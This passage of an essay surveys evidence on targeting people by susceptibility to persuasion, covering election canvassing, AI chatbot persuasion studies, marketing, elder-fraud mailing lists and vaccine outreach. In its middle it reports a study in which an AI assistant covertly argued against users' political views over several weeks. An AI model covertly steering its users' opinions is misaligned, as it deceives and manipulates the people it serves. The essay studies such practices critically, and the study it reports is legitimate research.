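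The new studies were run with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Voters first answered an online survey on dozens of topics. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and gave some a political pitch and others an unrelated message, and both groups later answered surveys about the candidates. Comparing only people who had opened the door made the estimates unusually precise. With these studies included, calls and doorstep conversations near a general election gained candidates an estimated 0.58 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.50 to a gain of 1.66.

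Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Contact in ballot-measure campaigns gained 3.2 points on average. Kalla and Broockman point out that voters in those contests have no party label to guide them. In a general election, most people already know which party they prefer, and by autumn they have heard whatever a canvasser could tell them. The New Republic reports a similar pattern for television advertisements, which have small effects everywhere but larger ones in House elections than at the top of the ticket.

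In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 5.9 points. That gain had disappeared among the same voters closer to election day, and the same canvassing in the last weeks of the race had no detectable effect. A campaign that trains a model on a summer trial may therefore rank voters by an effect that will be gone by November.

### Three campaigns that found their voters

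Kalla and Broockman found three exceptions close to an election, all in campaigns that had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. One was the Oregon letter about abortion, which moved 3.9 percent of recipients.

The second was in North Carolina in 2016, where Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, which the organisation had not expected. It removed many white voters from its list, and the same difference appeared in a later measurement.

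In Ohio, Working America used an early trial to choose which voters to canvass about the presidential race. Its conversations with them that autumn gained Hillary Clinton 2.75 points.

In a summary written for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman estimate that trial-based targeting in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. They are more cautious in their paper. Working America did not randomise its autumn canvassing, so the estimates compare how opinion changed among people it reached and people it did not. The four estimates for the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina average about 0.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and Kalla and Broockman warn that all three exceptions they report could be flukes. This is fair evidence that a trial can improve a contact list, but the evidence for the size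 of the improvement is weak.

A campaign with only a voter file is much less able to find persuadable voters. The political scientist Eitan Hersh argued in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that what campaigns can predict about voters depends largely on what each state's public records contain. Working America could act on its North Carolina result because the state records voters' race, which many states do not. No public file lists views on abortion, so the Oregon group had to survey voters, and most don't respond. Across Working America's studies, voters who called themselves independents, the obvious group to target instead, were not consistently easier to persuade than anyone else.

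### How much a perfect list could add

Choosing whom to contact helps only if some people respond more than others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential race. They ran experiments every week, 59 in all, testing 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. Effects were small regardless of who paid for the advertisement, what it contained or which party the viewer supported. People within one party may still respond differently in ways that these comparisons miss.

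A little arithmetic shows why the spread of effects matters so much. Suppose a contact gains 1 point on average, and let σ be the standard deviation of the effect across voters, a measure of how widely it varies. Let r be the correlation between the model's scores and the true effects, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a useless one. If the effects follow a bell curve, contacting the top fifth of voters by score gains about

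1 + 1.4 × r × σ points

| Spread of effects (σ) | Gain in top fifth, perfect scores (r = 1) | Gain in top fifth, weak scores (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 point | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 2.8 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

The last row has the spread that Nickerson and Rogers assumed in their Florida example, where scores tripled the votes a small campaign could win. The advertising experiments suggest that the upper rows are closer to the truth, at least for advertisements. In the first row, even perfect scores improve on a random list by less than half, and weak ones hardly improve on it.

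### Why the scores are noisy

Small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose half of uncontacted voters support a candidate and a call raises that to 51 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each arm of the trial is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

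where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.51. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. The answer is about 39,000 people per arm, or 78,000 in all. For an effect of 0.13 points, the average in the earlier field experiments, it is about 2.3 million per arm.

Those figures are for detecting one average effect. A susceptibility score requires more people, because the model has to estimate how the effect differs between groups. If the call's effect is 1 point larger in one half of the electorate than in the other, detecting that difference takes about 157,000 people per arm, four times as many as detecting a 1-point average effect.

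The Obama campaign's 2012 trial, with about 7,500 usable answers per arm, could reliably detect only average effects of 2.3 points or more. Cut into five equal bands, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so a band that gained 3 points could easily look like one that gained nothing. (The campaign's matching of similar voters would have narrowed these margins somewhat.)

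Surveying people beforehand greatly reduces how many people an experiment needs. If their earlier answers predict 80 percent of the variation in their later ones, 7,800 people per group can give the same precision as 39,000 without the earlier survey. But the campaign then depends on the minority of voters who will answer several surveys, and it cannot check their answers against their ballots, which are secret.

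### Tailoring messages to groups

Early studies of political tailoring compared messages matched to people's traits with messages chosen by simpler methods. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested messages about two policies. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. The first saw messages matched to traits such as age, gender and party, and the second saw messages picked at random. The third saw the single message that had done best in earlier tests, and the fourth, a control group, saw only neutral facts.

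Tailored messages had an advantage on immigration, but messages of every kind moved opinion on a universal basic income. MIT News reports that matching messages to one trait worked as well as matching them to several, and quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." If one trait is enough, a campaign that writes one leaflet for Democrats and another for Republicans may already get most of the benefit without detailed profiles of individual voters.

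Language models have made it inexpensive to write a different message for every voter, but it is not clear that tailoring makes the messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages with and without information about the reader's politics and demographics. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the best untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and Margetts conclude that the model's influence may come from the persuasiveness of its untailored messages.

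Many campaigns look for a good general message without any personal data on voters. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 advertising experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, testing 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. OpenAI's campaign rules allow this kind of testing.

### Cambridge Analytica and personality

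The most famous claims about tailoring came from Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump before the 2016 election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it held 4,000 to 5,000 pieces of data on every American adult and could use personality profiles to decide what each should hear. Some of its data came from a quiz app on Facebook that also collected information about users' friends. Facebook estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people.

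Two investigations found that Cambridge Analytica had misled people about data, but neither measured whether its advertisements changed votes. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users to collect their information. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which had seized the firm's files, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard, that it had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that some of its own staff doubted its predictions. The case therefore supports the privacy argument for refusing much better than it supports fears of irresistible manipulation.

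Later experiments did find that matching a message to personality can help slightly. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political advertisements, some rewritten by AI to suit different personalities. In a simulation of 100,000 viewers based on the results, replacing an advertisement of average mismatch with a well-matched one moved 2,490 viewers past the midpoint of a five-point scale. The scale measured how persuasive people found an advertisement, which is different from whether it changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of personalised AI persuasion, measures the two separately for this reason.

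Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether disclosure would protect people. In three studies, viewers saw a pop-up warning that an advertisement was tailored to their personality, but the tailored advertisements were still more persuasive. Labels like those Rubinstein proposes would let people know about the practice and object to it, but they may not make it less effective.

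### What personalisation adds to a conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes such conversations persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement before and after. Conversations moved people further than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 percent of the change.

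The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial view and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations paired with this information, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The last two methods also used traits such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method in any of the studies added more than 1 point.

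Information had a much larger effect than personalisation. Telling a model to fill the conversation with information made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so the bigger danger in these results is a model that makes false claims to everyone, which a rule against targeting would not prevent. However, the 0.43 points for personalisation measure only the benefit of knowing something about people in advance, because every chatbot in the study could respond to what people told it during the conversation.

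Experiments during real elections support the same conclusion. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. In Canada and Poland, people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates ended up about 10 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference.

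In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots without personalisation. The gap shrank by 1.6 points, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts and evidence shrank the gap by 7.7 points. Personalised conversations did more to make supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski say they would vote, a hint that personal information might matter for turnout, but the researchers found no matching result among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki.

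Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single general one, though both kinds of message changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points in most tests. By contrast, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it knew some demographic facts about the other person, but had no statistically reliable advantage without them. Because the debates compared GPT-4 with people, these results don't directly measure how much the information added to GPT-4's persuasiveness.

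Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Personalised messages raised more money than general ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A campaign that tailors its messages using guesses from a voter file could likewise do worse than with a general message if the guesses are wrong.

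In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbots never refused when told to argue about immigration or the minimum wage.

### Who moves most

If some people were reliably easier for a chatbot to persuade, a campaign could look for them, but there is little evidence so far of traits that would identify them. Lin and colleagues searched their results for traits that predicted a larger effect. The strongest predictor in Canada was trust in AI, while in Poland it was age, with older people persuaded less. These were exploratory searches through about 20 traits, which can easily turn up patterns by chance.

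Other studies have not confirmed the Canadian pattern. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found no sign that people who trusted AI to give reliable information responded differently. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested five traits, chosen in advance, that its researchers expected to make people more or less receptive. None reliably predicted whose views would change among 1,523 people whose data the researchers had set aside for this test.

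Campaigns may also need different lists of voters for changing minds and for prompting action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which chatbots asked nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that scored voters by how far their opinions moved would therefore miss many of the people it could get to act.

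### From survey answers to votes

Survey experiments can measure how a message affects people who pay attention to it, but they cannot show how many voters would pay attention during a campaign, whether the other side's messages would undo the effect, or whether people would vote the way they said they would. In the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

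Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much the setting affects persuasion. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Other users had an ordinary assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

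The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot measure on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert approach would have shifted about 1 percent of votes, an estimate indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent.

Much of the difference came from lack of exposure. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the assistant's home page. But exposure did not explain the whole difference. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Users in the covert group were also more likely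 to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

The study has its own limits. Its users were paid to take part and knew they were in an experiment, and Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the assistant's arguments brief. They tested one policy, not a choice between candidates. Still, a campaign normally has far less access to voters than an assistant they use every day does.

Experiments that measure actual votes are rarer, because researchers can see only vote totals, not individual votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by precinct, the smallest area for which officials report votes, and showed them more than 1.1 million times. They found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

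### Small effects in close races

A small effect can still decide a close election. Suppose a candidate trails by half a percentage point, and every voter the campaign persuades switches from the leader. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, so the campaign has to persuade one voter in 400 to erase it. The table shows how many people the campaign must reach to do that. Reaching them takes many more calls or knocks, since most people don't answer.

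| Effect of each contact | Where the estimate comes from | School-board race, 4,000 voters | State race, 1 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 points | Earlier studies near general elections | 7,700 | 1.9 million |
| 0.58 points | Calls and doorstep conversations near general elections | 1,700 | 431,000 |
| 2.75 points | Ohio voters chosen with an early trial | 360 | 91,000 |
| 3.23 points | Ballot measures | 310 | 77,000 |

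In the first row, the campaign would have to reach more people than the number who vote. In the third row, a good list makes the task manageable if the Ohio estimate is right, though a rival with an equally good list could cancel the gain.

School-board races often have no party labels, so the last row may be the best guide to them. A few volunteers could hold 310 conversations, but the district is too small for a suitable trial. The campaign may do better to talk to as many regular voters as it can.

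### Discouraging people from voting

A campaign can also gain by keeping its opponent's supporters at home. This is a different harm from persuasion, because voters who stay at home have no say in the result. Each one shifts the margin by only one vote, instead of the two gained by winning that voter over.

Turnout may be easier to model, however. Voter files record who voted, so a campaign can measure turnout for everyone in a trial without running a survey. That removes one of the main obstacles to building persuadability scores.

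Some evidence suggests that campaigns have chosen people to discourage from voting. In 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign listed millions of voters, including 3.5 million Black Americans, under the label "Deterrence". Evidence that such efforts work is much weaker. The Census Bureau's surveys show that Black turnout fell by about seven percentage points between 2012 and 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and nobody can say how much of the fall, if any, came from advertising.

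The closest experimental evidence comes from an ordinary advertising campaign against Trump in 2020, which Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) randomised across 2 million voters in battleground states. It raised turnout by about 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the drop, taken by itself, could be due to chance. They conclude that even large digital campaigns probably have modest turnout effects like these. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, talking to a chatbot that favoured the opposing candidate did not make people measurably less likely to say they would vote.

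Modest effects are a weaker reason to help discourage people from voting than to help persuade them. If persuasion scores barely work, refusing to provide them spares voters little harm and deprives honest campaigns of little. But almost no one has an honest reason to look for people who could be talked out of voting, apart from researchers and groups trying to protect turnout. Refusing everyone else would block almost no legitimate work, so under the break-even rule even a small chance of a small effect justifies refusing.

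## What happens when marketers and health agencies select by susceptibility

Campaigns cannot see how anyone voted, but a shop can see who bought, a phone company which customers left, and a clinic who came in for a vaccine. This makes commerce and public health better places to find out whether selecting people by susceptibility is harmful in itself or only in some uses.

Most of the harm from ranking people by susceptibility comes from how the rankings are used. Similar rankings can help a phone company keep its customers and have helped swindlers find elderly victims. But the ranking itself concentrates harm when the people who respond most also lose most. For vaccination, there is better evidence for sending everyone simple reminders than for selecting people by susceptibility.

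### Customers who are about to leave

Companies that want to keep customers usually predict who is most likely to leave and send those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile-phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up.

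Ascarza used the results to model how customers' responses varied, then compared a list of the customers most likely to leave with a list of those most responsive to the offer. Choosing by response reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing by risk. In some cases, making the offer to the riskiest customers increased departures. The companies did not test the two lists against each other, but the offer had been assigned at random, so Ascarza could use the data to estimate how each list would have done.

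A customer at high risk of leaving may have already decided to go, or an offer may remind her of a contract she had forgotten. Ascarza concludes that some retention programmes fail because they contact the wrong people, even when the offer is good.

Contacting customers who are likely to leave sometimes works. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a randomised trial with a large telecommunications company, putting likely leavers on a call list cut departures by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, or one customer kept for every 53 on the list. The result doesn't show whether a list of customers chosen for their likely response to a call would have kept more.

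People can weigh an offer of a gift or extra credit, so selecting those most likely to respond to one seems fairly harmless. But the most responsive customers may include some who are paying for a membership they never use.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on Facebook that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used people's page likes as a proxy. In a database of personality tests, for example, liking "Stargate" correlated with introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

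For a British beauty retailer, designers made five advertisements for introverts and five for extraverts. The campaign showed both kinds to both audiences.

| Advertisement | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

People who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but this amounted to only one extra sale for every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the second experiment, matched advertisements for a crossword app brought 1.31 times as many installations. Almost all of the increase came from people who prefer the familiar to the new. In the third, the researchers rewrote an advertisement for a puzzle game to suit its mostly introverted audience, promising a way to wind down after a hard day instead of "intense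 action". Installations per person reached rose by about 15 percent.

None of the experiments had a group that saw no advertisement, so they measured how the effects of two messages differed but not how much effect either one had. They mainly provide evidence about tailoring messages.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more serious problem in a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study. Within an audience, Facebook's software tends to show each advertisement to people it predicts will respond, so the women who saw the matched advertisements may have differed from those who saw the others. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later paper on advertising experiments, makes the same point about advertising platforms in general: each advertisement reaches a different mix of users, so a difference in results between two advertisements may be due to who saw them.

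A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose keen shoppers make 20 purchases per 100,000 people and everyone else makes 5, whichever advertisement they see. If keen shoppers are two thirds of the people who see the matched advertisement and one third of those who see the mismatched one, the purchase rates would be 15 and 10. Those are almost exactly the rates the study found, even though personality has no effect in this example.

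Matz and colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results, because it would have had to find keener shoppers among introverts for the introverts' advertisements and among extraverts for the extraverts' advertisements. Their argument makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the study is suggestive evidence of a small effect on sales.

The study also shows how selection can reveal private information. If an advertiser shows a link only to people who like a page associated with introversion, anyone who clicks it reveals to the advertiser that they are probably introverted, and has no way of knowing they have done so.

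Matz and colleagues suggest two further uses that they did not test. An advertiser could guide anxious people with early signs of depression towards professional help, or could show casino advertisements to people with traits linked to pathological gambling. Almost everyone would condemn the casino advertisements. Guiding people towards help is close to the psychiatrist's advertisement that Susser and colleagues would condemn. Matz and colleagues look mainly at what happens to the person afterwards, while Susser and colleagues look mainly at how the advertiser found that person.

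### Lists of people who answer scams

Fraud is the clearest case of harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, modelled which consumers were most likely to respond to its clients' mailings. In January 2021 it admitted that employees in one unit had knowingly sold lists of likely responders to fraudsters from July 2008 to July 2017.

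Epsilon sold data on more than 30 million consumers to schemes that sent out mass-produced letters. The letters told people that they had won a large prize, or that a psychic had something personal for them, and that they could collect it by paying a fee. People who paid got nothing of value, and the victims were disproportionately elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

Prosecutors charged Epsilon with one count of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, then agreed to defer prosecution if it met their terms. Epsilon had to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, and let consumers ask it not to sell their information. A second data firm, KBM Group, faced a similar charge that June. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that KBM had agreed to pay $42 million, including $33.5 million for victims.

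Some of the names came from other fraudulent clients and some from legitimate ones, including charities. A person who answers a charity's letters may also answer a swindler's, so data from the charity's appeal can help someone plan a fraud.

Fraudsters also have an easier statistical problem than campaigns or phone companies do. A likelihood ranking usually picks out people who would have acted anyway, but nobody pays a fee for an imaginary prize without first getting a letter about it. The rate of action without contact is zero, so for people with traits x

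τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X = x) − 0

For a fraudster, the treatment effect is the response rate, so a list of people who paid last time is enough, without a randomised trial or an uplift model. An assistant that refused to build uplift models but helped with ordinary response models would still be providing the easier method, which is the one that suits fraud.

Epsilon's staff kept selling after they knew that these and similar clients had been arrested, charged or convicted, so they share the blame for what the fraudsters did. The case is less relevant to an assistant that has been given a false story.

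### Insecure teenagers and heavy gamblers

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser that it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or needed "a confidence boost". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to show marketers how people express themselves. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers felt worthless. She also said it could tell when a girl deleted a selfie, which a beauty firm might take as a good moment to advertise. Meta, Facebook's parent company, denied her claims.

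Neither the document nor the testimony shows whether insecure teenagers bought more than anyone else. The beauty retailer in Matz and colleagues' experiment advertised to adult women according to how outgoing they were. Most people would object far more strongly to selecting girls by how bad they feel than to this, even if both groups saw the same truthful advertisement for the same lipstick.

British regulators have documented gambling firms encouraging people they should have left alone. In 2020 the Gambling Commission imposed a £13 million penalty on Caesars Entertainment for failures that included its handling of "VIPs", the high-spending customers whom casinos court with special treatment. One customer lost £240,000 in 13 months, although the firm knew they had previously barred themselves from gambling. Spending is a crude proxy for susceptibility, and firms can use it to select customers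 without a model.

In other cases, marketing reached vulnerable customers without anyone selecting them. The Commission fined Sky Betting and Gaming £1.17 million in 2022 for emailing an offer of free spins to more than 41,000 people who had excluded themselves from gambling. The firm had failed to take them off the list. Britain's data-protection regulator also investigated whether the firm had deliberately misused personal data to target vulnerable gamblers. In 2024 it reported no evidence of that, but it reprimanded the firm for sharing visitors' data with advertising companies before the visitors could consent.

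These findings did not depend on uplift models, but an example shows why such a model could make matters worse. Suppose a betting firm has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom have a gambling problem, and a budget for 100 bonuses. A bonus leads 4 percent of ordinary customers to bet more, and those who do lose an extra £5 each. It leads 40 percent of problem gamblers to bet more, and those who do lose an extra £200 each.

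| How the firm chooses 100 customers | Problem gamblers on the list | Customers who bet more | Their extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 5.8 | £419 |
| By response to the bonus | 50 | 22 | £4,010 |

The better list nearly quadruples the number who respond but multiplies their losses almost tenfold. All the numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever those who respond most also lose most. In general, a list changes people's welfare by about

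Σ τᵢ × bᵢ

where τᵢ is the treatment effect on person i and bᵢ is what acting is worth to that person, with a minus sign if it hurts them. Selecting by response makes τ as large as possible without looking at b. If acting is good for everyone, a better ranking does more good. If b is most negative where τ is highest, the ranking also seeks out the people whom the message hurts most.

### What vaccine outreach achieves

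For vaccination, b is positive for nearly everyone, so the main uncertainty is how much outreach changes what people do. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 819 randomised experiments that 174 public-health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram in the first year of Covid vaccination. The advertisements cost about $39 million and reached 2.1 billion people.

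On average they raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7 percent, or about one more person in 180. The cost per person influenced was $3.41. Knowledge of how to get a vaccine rose most, by 1.23 points. They had no detectable average effect on willingness to be vaccinated, or on whether people trusted the organisation as a source of information about Covid.

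To estimate the cost of an extra vaccination, the researchers compared survey answers with vaccination rates across 2,710 American counties and found a correlation of 0.6. Dividing $3.41 by 0.6 gives $5.68, far below the $49 to $68 that other researchers estimated for Ohio's vaccine lottery. But the estimate is accurate only if people whose answers changed because of an advertisement got vaccinated at the rate calculated from the county figures, and the data did not include individual vaccinations. One of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, and Meta had funded some of the others' work.

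Studies that measured vaccination itself are less encouraging. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports three large studies, two of them randomised, in which posts from the UN children's agency UNICEF had no effect on coverage in Ukraine, India or Pakistan. The posts ran in early 2022, when many people who wanted a vaccine had already had one. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports more mixed results from two trials in Nigeria. Hesitancy fell in one, and vaccination rose in the other, though the rise could have been due to chance.

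Text messages have a better record. *Mobile Phone Text Message Reminders to Improve Vaccination Uptake* combined 25 studies covering 64,536 people and found that people who got reminders were 1.09 times as likely to be vaccinated. If 50 in 100 people would get a vaccine without a reminder, about 54 or 55 would with one.

*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* compared messages on a much larger scale. (A megastudy tests many interventions at once.) It included more than 3.66 million patients of the American pharmacy chain CVS who had already had their first course of Covid vaccine. Offering a free ride to the pharmacy along with two ordinary booster reminders had no measurable additional effect, and the different reminders worked about equally well. One of the best suggested a day, time and branch that matched the patient's last vaccination, using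 personal records only to make the appointment convenient.

Other kinds of tailoring have added little. In a trial described in *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake*, a review of programmes for older adults, 24 percent of people got a Covid vaccine after a culturally tailored message from their doctor's practice, 23.1 percent after a standard message and 21.7 percent after none. J-PAL's *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* describes an attempt to match messages to individual patients. Researchers had tested 18 messages about flu vaccines, and they used a model to estimate from the results that vaccination would have been substantially higher if each patient had received the message that best suited people like them. Such estimates tend to be too high, because a message that did best in a small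 group may have done so by chance. The researchers therefore planned a new trial in which the model would choose the messages in advance.

### When selection beats reaching everyone

In the New York trial of financial-aid reminders, Athey and colleagues estimate that texting and emailing the best-chosen half of the students would have kept around 75 percent of the benefit of contacting all of them. The 2017 reminders raised early applications by 6.4 percentage points among 25,167 students. These figures give the following rough totals.

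| Who gets reminders | Students contacted | Extra early applications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25,167 | 1,610 |
| The best-chosen half | 12,584 | 1,210 |
| A random half | 12,584 | 805 |

When only 12,584 reminders can be sent, choosing recipients well gains 50% more applications than choosing them at random. But contacting everyone gains 400 more applications than contacting only the students on the best list. Since a text costs almost nothing, a college that used the model to leave students out would probably do worse than one without a model. The list would be more useful for deciding who should get an hour with an adviser.

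A recent flu vaccination trial suggests that selecting patients by susceptibility helps much more with incentives than with reminders. Moran, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Lottery Incentives for Influenza Vaccination*, randomly assigned 57,579 patients to no contact, a reminder, one dollar in cash or a scratch-off lottery ticket. Reminders worked about equally well for everyone, so ranking patients would hardly help. With incentives, the most responsive quarter of patients were three to four times as likely to respond as the least responsive quarter. If the other two quarters fall evenly in between, giving incentives only to the top quarter would produce 1.5 to 1.6 times as many vaccinations per incentive as giving them out at random.

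A health system's list of patients who respond to a lottery ticket may also be a fair guide to who would respond to a bonus from a casino. Moran and colleagues estimated responsiveness from health records and local characteristics. Hospitals have good reason to guard those records, and the scores need the same protection.

Selection could help the health department most with phone calls. In one trial of pneumonia vaccination from the review of older adults, 16.5 percent of people were vaccinated after a nurse's call, compared with 7.2 percent after a text and 5.7 percent after an email. Nurses can make only a limited number of calls, so the department could text every family about measles first and save the calls for those who do not book. An assistant that suggested this would help the department more than one that immediately ranked all 4,000 families.

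### The families who respond least

Choosing the people most likely to respond can mean passing over those most in need. In New York, this approach would have favoured students who just needed to be "nudged" over the finish line, as Athey and colleagues put it. Vaccine advertising shows a similar pattern, since it was more reliable at teaching people where to get vaccinated than at making them willing to do it.

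*Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* reports that a campaign aimed at women aged 18 to 44 in large cities raised the share who remembered the advertisements by 11.6 points, the largest effect of the five campaigns studied. Across the campaigns, belief in the importance of vaccination rose by at most 3.2 points, and worry about side effects did not change significantly. So the people a model labels "hesitant but reachable" may mostly be people who were willing to be vaccinated but had not got round to it.

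For measles, the choice between these two kinds of list has medical consequences. Outbreaks spread where unvaccinated people live close together, so a vaccination in such a neighbourhood protects more people than one in a highly vaccinated suburb. Suppose 100 calls would bring eight extra vaccinations in the suburb or five in the neighbourhood, but each of the five would prevent twice as much illness. Ranking by response alone favours the suburb by eight to five, while ranking by response multiplied by benefit favours the neighbourhood by ten to eight.

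Recent measles campaigns have often selected by need. During an outbreak in Birmingham in 2023 and 2024, health officials offered clinics at 25 schools with the highest numbers and proportions of unprotected children, according to *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak*. First-dose coverage among people aged 1 to 25 rose by 1.1 percent in the outbreak period and by 0.6 percent in the period used for comparison, a difference of 2,230 doses. The difference cannot all be attributed to the clinics, because family doctors ran catch-up campaigns at the same time and fear of an outbreak can itself lead parents to vaccinate their children.

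All five people with confirmed measles in a Glasgow outbreak in spring 2025 belonged to the Roma community. *Preventing Transmission of Measles in Govanhill, Glasgow* (Benson, 2026) describes how the health service added drop-in clinics, worked with peer educators and recorded messages in the local Romani dialect, which has no written form. A model trained on responses to English letters might have classified these families as impossible to persuade, even though their low response would have been due more to the letters than to the families themselves.

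The choice of channel can leave people out too. The UNICEF researchers note that men dominate Facebook use in India and Pakistan, so a Facebook campaign there can miss many mothers before anyone is scored for susceptibility.

### What separates the cases

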